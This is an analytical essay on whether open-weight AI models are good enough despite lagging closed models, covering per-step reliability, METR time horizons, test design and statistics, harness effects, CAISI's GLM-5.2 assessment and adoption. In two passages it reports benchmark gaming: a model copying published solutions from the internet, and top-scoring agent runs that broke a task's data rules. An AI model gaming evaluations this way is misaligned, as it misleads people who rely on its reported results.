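On the easy task, 99% and 97.3% look almost the same. But an agent, a model that carries out a task through many actions, may have to do twenty easy things in a row, and one mistake can spoil the result. If every step must succeed and the failures are independent, the chance of finishing is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% for the closed model and 0.973²⁰ ≈ 58% for the open-weight model.

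Over a twenty-step job, a gap of less than two points per step becomes a gap of 24 points. To finish 95% of such jobs, a model would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time, so the closed model isn't good enough either. A threshold should therefore apply to the whole job, because a model with a high success rate on each step can still fail too many jobs.

Catching mistakes greatly changes the result. Suppose a program detects every failed step and lets the model retry it once, with the same chance of success as on the first attempt. The open-weight model then gets 99.9% of steps right and finishes almost 99% of the jobs, far more than the closed model does without the check. In this example, adding a good check improves the completion rate much more than adding a logit of capability.

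That depends on the second attempt being independent of the first, which often isn't true. louismegatron, a forum user, used the same assumption to calculate that Chinese open-weight models could match most of their closed American rivals on METR's tasks by trying twice. After objections, louismegatron looked at the results for individual tasks and withdrew the claim. Beyond a certain length, Kimi K2 Thinking failed some tasks almost every time while closed models sometimes solved them, and trying again doesn't help much when a model almost always fails.

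METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the same pattern for a closed model, GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third come out right half the time, the overall success rate is 50%. A second attempt would raise that to 75% if failures were independent, but with METR's pattern it raises it to only 58%, and more attempts can't raise it past 67%.

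A company that does the same kind of job every day might find that the model always gets that job right, even though the model's average success rate for jobs of that length is 50%. The model might also always get it wrong, and the company can't tell which from the average.

### Does either model do an eight-hour job?

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. The length is the time a skilled human needs, and has nothing to do with how long the model works. Mozilla used METR's data to compare open-weight and closed models in this way. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months, and a doubling time of 5.5 months for the horizon of closed models. In 4.4 months the horizon therefore grows by a factor of

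2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Dividing by 1.74 gives about 7 hours for open-weight models. Mozilla concluded that either model can handle tasks under eight hours and that neither can handle tasks over twelve.

A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the model fails half of the 12-hour tasks, and it can fail shorter ones too. METR warns against handing over all shorter tasks to a model on the basis of its 50% horizon.

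METR's formula makes it possible to estimate how often the two models would succeed. For a task of length t and a model with a 50% horizon h, the success rate is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert lists an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, and together with the 12 hours this gives a β of about 0.6. If the open-weight model has the same β and a horizon 1.74 times shorter, the success rates are as follows.

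| Length of task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 76% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 58% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 48% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 42% |

On an eight-hour task, both models fail about half the time. That may be acceptable to a programmer who can quickly test the result and discard it if it fails, but few people would say the model can do the job. If the required success rate is 80%, Opus 4.6 is good enough for tasks of up to 70 minutes and the open-weight model for tasks of up to 40 minutes. Success keeps declining as tasks get longer, with no sudden change at twelve hours.

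Mozilla is right that the two models are close. A factor of 1.74 in task length is only about a third of a logit on this curve, and the success rates never differ by more than about 8 percentage points. For many users, that difference would be too small to justify a higher price. But similar success rates don't mean that both models are good enough.

The figures are also very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the horizon of Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 61 hours. In March, METR (2026) tested how much its results depend on the choice of tasks and method. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a factor of 1.67, which is almost as large as the supposed difference between closed and open-weight models. METR attributes most of this drop to a handful of optimisation tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well, and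 suspects noise.

The steepness of the curve is also uncertain. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. On this steeper curve, the same factor of 1.74 would produce a difference of 12 or 13 points in the middle.

The time horizon for open-weight models is the least well supported of these numbers. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current set of tasks, includes no open-weight models in its new estimates. METR had tested some on the earlier set and found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were at about the level of the leading models of late 2024. That lag is longer than Mozilla's estimate, though it is for older models.

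Epoch's index also suggests a larger difference. When Epoch launched it, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly double the time horizon. If that still held in early 2026, the eight-point gap would mean a threefold difference in time horizon, and the open-weight model's horizon would be about 4 hours instead of 7.

The upper end of Mozilla's claim was already out of date when Mozilla published it in September. In April, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached a 50% horizon of about 17 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long.

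Horizons are least useful for jobs that require the highest reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Its present set has 228 tasks in total. METR also times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. An employee who knows the code may need much less time for the same task, so a company can't directly compare the time a job takes its own staff with a model's horizon.

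### An argument for ignoring the lag

When people say that an open-weight model is good enough and the lag therefore doesn't matter, they rely on four premises about the task:

1. The requirement is fixed.
2. The open-weight model meets it reliably.
3. Further capability adds no value.
4. The payoff does not depend on what other people's models can do.

If all four premises are true, the user can ignore the lag and choose a model on other grounds. The open-weight model does the job now and will keep doing it, and the user would neither gain anything from a better model nor lose anything because others have one. People who make this argument usually defend only the second premise, but the other three can fail even if the model performs perfectly.

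A downloaded model that is good enough for a task today can fall below the threshold later, because the model stays the same while the requirement may rise. A regulator may demand fewer errors, or users may give the model longer and harder jobs once the short ones go well. Customers may also get used to better work from other suppliers. For example, the quality a translation agency's clients accept next year may depend on what other agencies deliver, even though the agency doesn't compete with anyone over a single text.

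The second premise is false if the model fails too often on the actual work. The model may have done well on a benchmark that only loosely resembles the job, or been tested on single steps when the job has twenty. The inputs can also change, for instance when a big supplier redesigns its invoices. Users need to test the model on their own work to find out.

The third premise is the easiest to overlook, because a model can clear the threshold and still be well below the ceiling. In the invoice example, a model that gets 97% right, with a clerk checking everything, clears the 26% threshold and gains the department $1.43 per invoice. A model that gets 99.9% right makes the clerk unnecessary and gains $1.89, after subtracting the cost of the rare unnoticed error. The first model was good enough, but the department would still pay up to 46 cents more per invoice for the second. The premise is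 also false if a better model finishes jobs that the user had not thought of automating.

The fourth premise is false if the user has an opponent who benefits from a better model, such as a rival trader, the opposing party in a lawsuit, or an attacker looking for a way into a network. The user may then lose even if their own model meets every requirement in the specification.

If a premise is false, this argument for ignoring the lag fails, but the lag still may not matter. Suppose the department needs 98% accuracy because nobody has time to check, and the open-weight model gets 90% right and the best closed model 94%. The second premise is false, but paying for the closed model wouldn't help because it also falls short. The department has to keep its clerks or find a quick way to check.

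## How to find out whether a model clears the threshold

Calling an open-weight model good enough for a job is a claim about its success rate on that job. People often support the claim with a published benchmark score, which is a sensible way to choose models to try but weak evidence that any of those models will succeed at the job.

### Why a public score is weak evidence

Models' success rates can fall sharply when tasks get harder, and their scores on easier tasks may not predict how far each will fall. Z.ai reports on its download page *GLM-5.2-FP8* that GLM-5.2 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85%. The Terminal-Bench team measured 5.1% for GLM-5.2 and 21.1% for Opus 4.8 on the 74 harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 3.0.

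Broad averages can mislead too. *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), an article by the investment firm Gradient, collects results from the testing company Vals AI. Kimi K3 was within half a point of Claude Fable 5 on Vals AI's overall index and within 0.2 points on questions about long credit agreements, but it came 33rd of 90 models on mortgage tax.

Some public scores are also wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 731 programming tasks of a widely used benchmark and repaired or removed 480 of them. It also found that one leading model had copied the published solution from the internet on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. With the website blocked, the model solved only 237 of them. Public scores probably overstate the ability of open-weight models, since these trail closed models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones.

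### Cases, pass mark and sample size

The accounts department from the earlier example needs 98 of every 100 invoices copied correctly. It should draw its test cases at random from recent invoices, so that bad scans and odd layouts turn up as often as they do in real work. It also has to count only fully correct results. In *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), AI agents attempted 274 office-type tasks and could earn partial credit. About half of the attempts earned at least 80% of the credit, but only 26% got everything right.

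If the model gets 97 of 100 invoices right, its true success rate could be well above or below 97%. The Wilson interval gives the plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.97 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 91.5% to 99%. So the model may be good enough, or it may make four times as many errors as the department can accept.

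The better-known formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 93.7% to 100.3%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. After 100 successes in 100 trials, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that the formula's intervals are too narrow for small tests, and they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson intervals for pass/fail data.

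Confirming a very low failure rate takes more cases. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 cases without a failure. The department therefore needs at least about 300 cases with no failures to claim, at the usual 95% confidence, that a model fails less than 1% of the time. If one failure occurs, it needs about 475 cases in total to make the same claim.

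The department should set the pass mark before seeing any results. The table shows how often models of different quality would pass three possible tests, assuming errors are independent.

| Pass mark | True rate 97% | True rate 98% | True rate 99% | True rate 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 errors in 100 | 42% | 68% | 92% | over 99% |
| No errors in 150 | 1% | 5% | 22% | 86% |
| At most 12 errors in 1,000 | under 1% | 4% | 79% | over 99% |

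A 97% model has a 42% chance of passing the obvious test, which requires 98 out of 100. If the department tries five such models, the chance that at least one passes is 93%. Lowering the pass mark after a near miss has much the same effect. Requiring a clean run of 150 rarely lets a 97% model through, but it also rejects most 99% models, which are good enough. Only the larger test is reasonably good at both rejecting 97% models and passing 99% models.

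These numbers are valid only if each case is drawn independently from the department's work. Three hundred invoices from one supplier are closer to a single case, because a model that misreads the layout once will probably misread it every time. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals calculated without accounting for such clusters are too narrow.

### Repeated runs

Running the same case several times shows whether a success was luck, although the repeats don't count as new cases. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet attempted each task five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, an older open-weight model, on 32 test scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Even so, its overall score hardly changed between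 runs, with a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100.

Whole-benchmark scores vary more in other tests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several open-weight coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6 points. Setting the model to always pick its most likely next token didn't remove the variation. An agent based on Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 76% of them at least once in five attempts, but 49% in all five.

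A user who checks the results and can retry may care about the 76%, while one who runs each job once without checking gets the 63.5%. If cases are easy to get, as invoices are, the department learns more about its average from 300 different invoices than from 30 invoices run ten times each. A software team with only 30 suitable tasks has to run them repeatedly.

Ranking models takes far more runs than most teams can manage. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent and an open-weight model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than the average results varied between pairings. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

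They also read the code that each run produced. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, had broken the task's rules about data. A team that looked only at scores would have picked one that broke the rules. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained, which is a good reason to test on the most recent cases.

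### How much the harness changes the result

Gradient's article also compares two scores for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 88.3 and 80.9, as evidence that results depend on the harness. The higher score comes from the model's developer, Moonshot AI, which ran the test in its own harness, Kimi Code, according to the model's download page, *Kimi K3*. The lower score comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a ranking for which Vals AI ran nearly every model in the same harness, Terminus 2. The 7.4-point gap equals between six and seven of the 89 tasks.

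The harness probably explains only part of that gap. Moonshot's page lists Claude Fable 5 at 88.0, which Artificial Analysis measured in Terminus 2, but Vals AI measured 80.5 for Fable 5 in the same harness. That 7.5-point difference is about as large as the whole gap for Kimi K3, and the choice of harness can't explain it. Moonshot also reports that on DeepSWE, Kimi K3 scores 67.5 in Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code, and 67.3 in a minimal one, so Kimi Code doesn't add seven points on every benchmark.

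Different time limits are a likely reason that Z.ai reports a score of 81.0 for GLM-5.2 in Terminus 2 while Vals AI reports 67.8. Z.ai allowed up to four hours per task, while Vals AI's runs averaged under 14 minutes. For GPT-5.5, Vals AI found a score 19 points lower in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus 2, but the benchmark's official leaderboard shows a score 5 points higher in Codex. The harness alone is unlikely to explain both results.

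Kimi K3 and Fable 5 are level in both sets of figures, at about 88% in one and about 81% in the other. The discrepancy doesn't matter to a buyer who is only comparing the two models, but a buyer who requires 85% would accept both on one set of figures and reject both on the other.

Controlled studies usually find that the harness has a smaller effect. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On their larger set of tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were under 5 points. On their hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Across three harnesses, Dan and colleagues found that scores varied by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker open-weight model.

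Scores varied more between harnesses on office tasks. In Harness-Bench, Kimi K3 scored 60.0 in Claude Code and 69.5 in OpenCode. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, ranged from 25.9 to 65.1 across seven harnesses. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences are noise, but a 39-point gap is too large to be noise. In Liu and Han's exceptions, OpenCode was neither consistently better nor consistently worse. It scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above one of them with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

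A competent harness typically changes a leading open-weight model's score by a few points, while a badly matched one can ruin a small model's score. A few points can decide whether a model reaches 98%, so the department has to test the model with the harness, time limit and weights (compressed or uncompressed) that it will use in practice.

### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provided an example of careful independent testing with its assessment of GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, in the compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve to customers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on science questions and competition mathematics, to check that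 the set-up worked. CAISI has since tested GLM-5.3 as well.

CAISI then ran nine benchmarks in four fields. For tasks that required an agent, it used one simple harness and, on most of them, a fixed token budget. The table gives six of the results, with standard errors. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of a result.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
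| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |

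CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall, although GPT-5.2 was six months older. That overall rating covers both school-level mathematics, where GLM-5.2, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are nearly equal, and PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scores almost twice as high as GLM-5.2.

CAISI and Z.ai report nearly the same score for GLM-5.2 on science questions (91.4 and 91.2), but they disagree about software. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks private, so nobody could have trained on them. Training for public tests may explain some of the disagreement, but Z.ai's own table shows GLM-5.2 trailing Opus 4.8 by 21 points on NL2Repo, another coding benchmark. It seems more likely that the model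 is good at some kinds of programming and clearly behind at others.

CAISI's figures depend on its set-up too. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and budget. Its capability tests used versions of the closed models with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers might see more refusals, especially in cyber work. Outsiders can't check PortBench because it is private.

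### Two ways to be wrong

A test can pass a model that later fails or reject one that would have done the job. In the invoice example, where nobody checks the results, a model that is 97% accurate loses the department an average of $1.07 per invoice, while one that is 99% accurate earns it 97 cents. Passing the first model therefore costs about as much per invoice as rejecting the second, but different people notice and pay for the two mistakes.

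When a bad model passes the test, the department and any suppliers who receive the wrong amount pay to correct the errors. The model's developer usually bears little of this cost and has an incentive to publish scores from the most favorable set-up. The errors eventually come to light, but a clerk can find them sooner by checking the first 300 live invoices. At 50 cents each, this costs $150, which is less than the cost of two unnoticed errors.

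When a good model fails the test, the developer loses a customer and the department keeps its clerks or pays for a closed model. A hospital that can't send its records to an outside service may end up with no model at all. Nobody sees this loss, because nobody runs the rejected model on real work. Companies blame employees for approving a bad model but never for rejecting a good one, so they are likely to reject good models more often than they realise.

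A broken set-up is also easy to mistake for a weak model. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They link Qwen3.8-27B's poor results in OpenCode to answers cut off by a length limit. Sometimes the test itself is at fault. Dan and colleagues describe a task that no system had solved because the hidden test required a program's name without its ".app" ending, a detail missing from the instructions. Once they added it, all five systems they tested solved the task.

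So before rejecting a model, the department should reproduce one of its published scores, as CAISI did, and read the failures. If the model keeps giving the total with tax where the answer key has the total without it, the department should fix the instructions and rerun the test on new invoices.

A passing result can also become outdated. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the company hosting a model can change its software or version at any time. A department that runs downloaded weights on its own machines avoids that risk.

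## Tasks with a ceiling, where the lag matters little

Users can ignore the lag if a task has a fixed requirement, an open-weight model meets it reliably, a better model would add nothing, and other people's models make no difference. Routine work on documents and recordings comes closest to meeting these conditions, because the answer is already in the text or recording and the user isn't competing with anyone. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), which describes a hospital pilot, found that usefulness differed in practice between reworking a supplied text and open-ended writing.

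Even in this kind of work, the same model can be good enough for one use and not for another.

### Extracting data from documents

A hospital's radiology archive may hold millions of reports, which are hard to search because every radiologist words them differently. To make them searchable, a model has to sort each report's contents into the fields of a template. It also has to run inside the hospital, and cheaply enough to process the whole archive.

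Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, structured radiology reports at a Munich hospital with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a single GPU. The model picks one of 150 templates in three steps, first by type of scan, then by body region, then by diagnosis or clinical question, and fills in the fields. It produced structured output for 96.5% of 2.19 million reports. At 1,258 reports an hour, one GPU needs about ten weeks to process the archive.

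Five trainee radiologists corrected 920 of the results. They left 88.7% of the fields unchanged, and found content that wasn't in the original in 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. But a report has about 27 fields, and every field was right in only 8% of the X-ray reports and 26% of the CT reports. These figures exclude reports for which the model had picked an unsuitable template, and in a random sample it picked a suitable one 82% of the time.

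That is probably good enough for a researcher who wants to find a few thousand patients with a certain kind of fracture and will read the original reports anyway, but not for a doctor who would treat a patient from the structured version alone. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about open models that answer questions from patient files. Several retrieved information accurately but made enough clinically significant errors that a clinician should stay in charge.

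An old model is enough for some tasks. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) used Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. The reports already contained standard rating scales, so the model needed little medical knowledge, and a general-purpose model was sufficient.

To process invoices and forms, a model first has to read the page. The most widely used public test, OmniDocBench v1.6, has 1,651 PDF pages and averages a model's scores for text, formulas and tables. OvisOCR2 has only 0.8 billion parameters and scores 96.58, according to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026). Two other very small models score 96.83 and 96.87, so there is little room for improvement.

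Models still have room to improve on messier pages. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists five specialised models that score between 77 and 85 on a "wild" version of the test. On scanned and photographed pages, *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) gives the open-weight dots.ocr, with 3 billion parameters, a score of 86.4, well ahead of the closed GPT-5.2 at 78.7 but behind Gemini-3 Pro at 89.2. A department whose suppliers send clean PDFs may therefore need only a tiny model, while one that gets phone photos of crumpled receipts would still benefit from a better model.

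Reading a page correctly is also easier than finding the right amount on it. The *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-OCR scored 93.7 on a test of extracting key information and 86.1 on handwritten documents. Neither score shows that it would get 98 of 100 invoices completely right, so the accounts department from the earlier example still has to run its own test.

Questions about long documents are harder still. In *SynthDocBench* (2026), the open-weight Qwen3.5-VL-122B came second of eight models, behind Gemini-3.1-Pro and ahead of GPT-5.4, both closed models. But it answered only 65.5% of the questions correctly, which isn't reliable enough for anyone who needs the right answer without checking.

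### Classification

*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is about labelling head-scan reports by how recent a brain haemorrhage was. Hospitals can use the labels to select patients for studies and to monitor imaging software. The set of labels is fixed, and patient records generally can't leave the hospital.

Mansuri and colleagues had the closed model GPT-4o label 2,000 real reports. Then they trained Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model from Google, to give the same labels. On 100 reports that radiologists had labelled, the trained model got every label right in 85, compared with 86 for GPT-4o and 66 for Gemma before the training. The researchers estimate that a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory would be enough for both training and daily use.

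The training data mattered more than the training method. When GPT-4o wrote 2,000 artificial reports instead of labelling real ones, the model trained on them got only 58 of 100 right, fewer than it got without any training. A hospital copying this approach therefore needs real reports.

The test used only 100 reports, so the trained model's true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so matching it is little evidence that the trained model would match today's closed models. The trained model also copied GPT-4o's mistakes, and both reported too many fresh haemorrhages. A hospital that was satisfied with GPT-4o's labels can now produce equally good ones on its own machine. But about one report in seven still contains an error, so a better model could well be worth having.

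### Transcription, translation and crop diagnosis

Testers measure transcription by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) found a rate of 6.45% for the best closed system, Scribe v2, and 8.12% for the best open-weight one, seamless-m4t-v2-large. In a 1,000-word recording, that is about 65 errors versus 81, a difference a university would hardly notice if it wanted to make old interviews searchable.

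However, that open-weight model's licence forbids commercial use. The best one a company can use freely has an error rate of 16.64%, or about 166 errors per 1,000 words. Here, the licence reduces the accuracy available to the company far more than the lag does.

In March 2026, 74 of the 86 speech recognition models on the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) were open-source, so users have many to choose from. Telephone calls remain difficult, though, and in *Responsible ASR* (2026) well-known open models had error rates of around 28% on English calls and 43% on Hindi ones. Their developers had trained them mostly on recordings of people reading aloud into good microphones, while customers call from noisy places on lines that cut off part of the sound. A call centre would have to train a model on its own recordings or look for a commercial service that does better.

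Translation has a ceiling only for some uses. A buyer translating a foreign supplier's email needs the price and delivery date to be right, and more elegant wording adds nothing. A bilingual colleague can check a few dozen such translations in an afternoon. But a publisher selling a translated novel can keep benefiting from better models.

Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. A more capable model that needs an internet connection, as most closed models do, is useless there. Mozilla's example doesn't include an error rate, which matters because a farmer can lose part of a harvest to a wrong diagnosis.

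### What fits on one graphics card

Many of these tasks need only a small model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier on average. Its example was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500.

The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, which must hold both the model's weights and the text it is working on. Compressed weights take up about half a byte per parameter, so the card has room for a model with about 40 billion parameters. If the model reasons at length before it answers, the text takes up more memory, and the card has room for only about 25 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's figures.

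LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, seven months after OpenAI's o1 reached 75%. The average lag in the data was similar on three of the four measures, at 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 on a test of general knowledge and 7.4 on GPQA Diamond. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

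Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag may be somewhat longer in real use than on benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this explanation, although voters also reward style.

In September 2026, Mozilla put the best model for a single GPU 23 points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best model for a single server 10 points below. In Epoch AI's data from August 2025, the gap between the best small model and GPT-5 was 16 points. The larger gap in 2026 doesn't show that small models have fallen further behind, because the index has since changed and now contains harder tests. For tasks like the ones above, the 23-point gap may not matter, since much of the index measures research and long coding jobs.

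### Who uses open-weight models

In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They said companies chose these models for their low cost, customisation and performance close to that of leading American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

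IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. Cursor's users want the strongest coding agent they can get, so coding in Cursor is a poor example of a task with a ceiling.

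DoorDash told the investigators that it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, though one model that is part of a larger system would take up to six months to replace. If that is true, several models are good enough for most of DoorDash's uses, and those uses don't depend on any one model's lead.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would miss their use entirely. Other measures have gaps too:

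| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent through OpenRouter, August 2026 | Eight of the ten most-used models were open-weight, seven of them Chinese | Everyone who buys directly from a developer or runs a model privately |
| Mozilla's survey of developers, 2026 | 79% used open models, 71% closed ones and 50% both | How much work each model does |
| Downloads from the leading repository of open models | 41% were of Chinese models | Whether anyone used the model after downloading it |

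OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models, so its customers can switch easily and have good reason to look for low prices. Its figures therefore probably overstate the open-weight share of all AI use. The 41% figure comes from the House investigation, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

When the survey asked about obstacles to using open models, only 17% of developers said the models weren't good enough, while 27% named the cost of computing and 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on the tools for running open models rather than on the models themselves. These results fit the view that open-weight models are already good enough for many tasks.

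But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and build American alternatives, so they have a reason to make the dependence look large. The companies they investigated have a reason to make it look small.

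### Cheap closed models can do these jobs too

When an open-weight model is good enough for a job, closed competitors often are too, and some of them are very cheap. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the Intelligence Index score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Moonshot charges the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 on the index in late October, while GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57.

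Artificial Analysis also lists the models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. All of them come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so neither Kimi nor GLM is included. Mozilla's claim that an open model comes within two points of Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price is therefore of limited use to a buyer with a routine task. That buyer should compare the open-weight model with the cheapest closed model that can do the job, and Fable 5 is far from the cheapest.

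Prices for a fixed level of capability are also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. It fell by about 47% per quarter, or a factor of 13 per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

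The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% per quarter. At that rate, it has dropped by about 75% after four months, when the average open-weight model catches up. Two years later, the price is falling by 32% per quarter. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok concludes that open models threaten the leading labs less than it appears, because the labs' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level.

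This argument is convincing on price, but open-weight models may be one reason closed ones are so cheap. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium when they first reach a new level of capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly suggests that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, since small open models catch up within a year. If nobody published weights, OpenAI might not have to sell GPT-6.2 Sol for so little.

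The factor of 13 is also uncertain for routine work, because Roodman and Bye measured it on mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price of reading invoices may have fallen at a different rate. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold per year, depending on the task and level of performance.

For many users, the model's price soon stops mattering anyway. In the invoice example, the model costs one cent per invoice, while a clerk's check costs 50 cents, so even a tenfold cut in the model's price would save the department less than a cent per invoice.

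### Sending only the hard cases to a strong model

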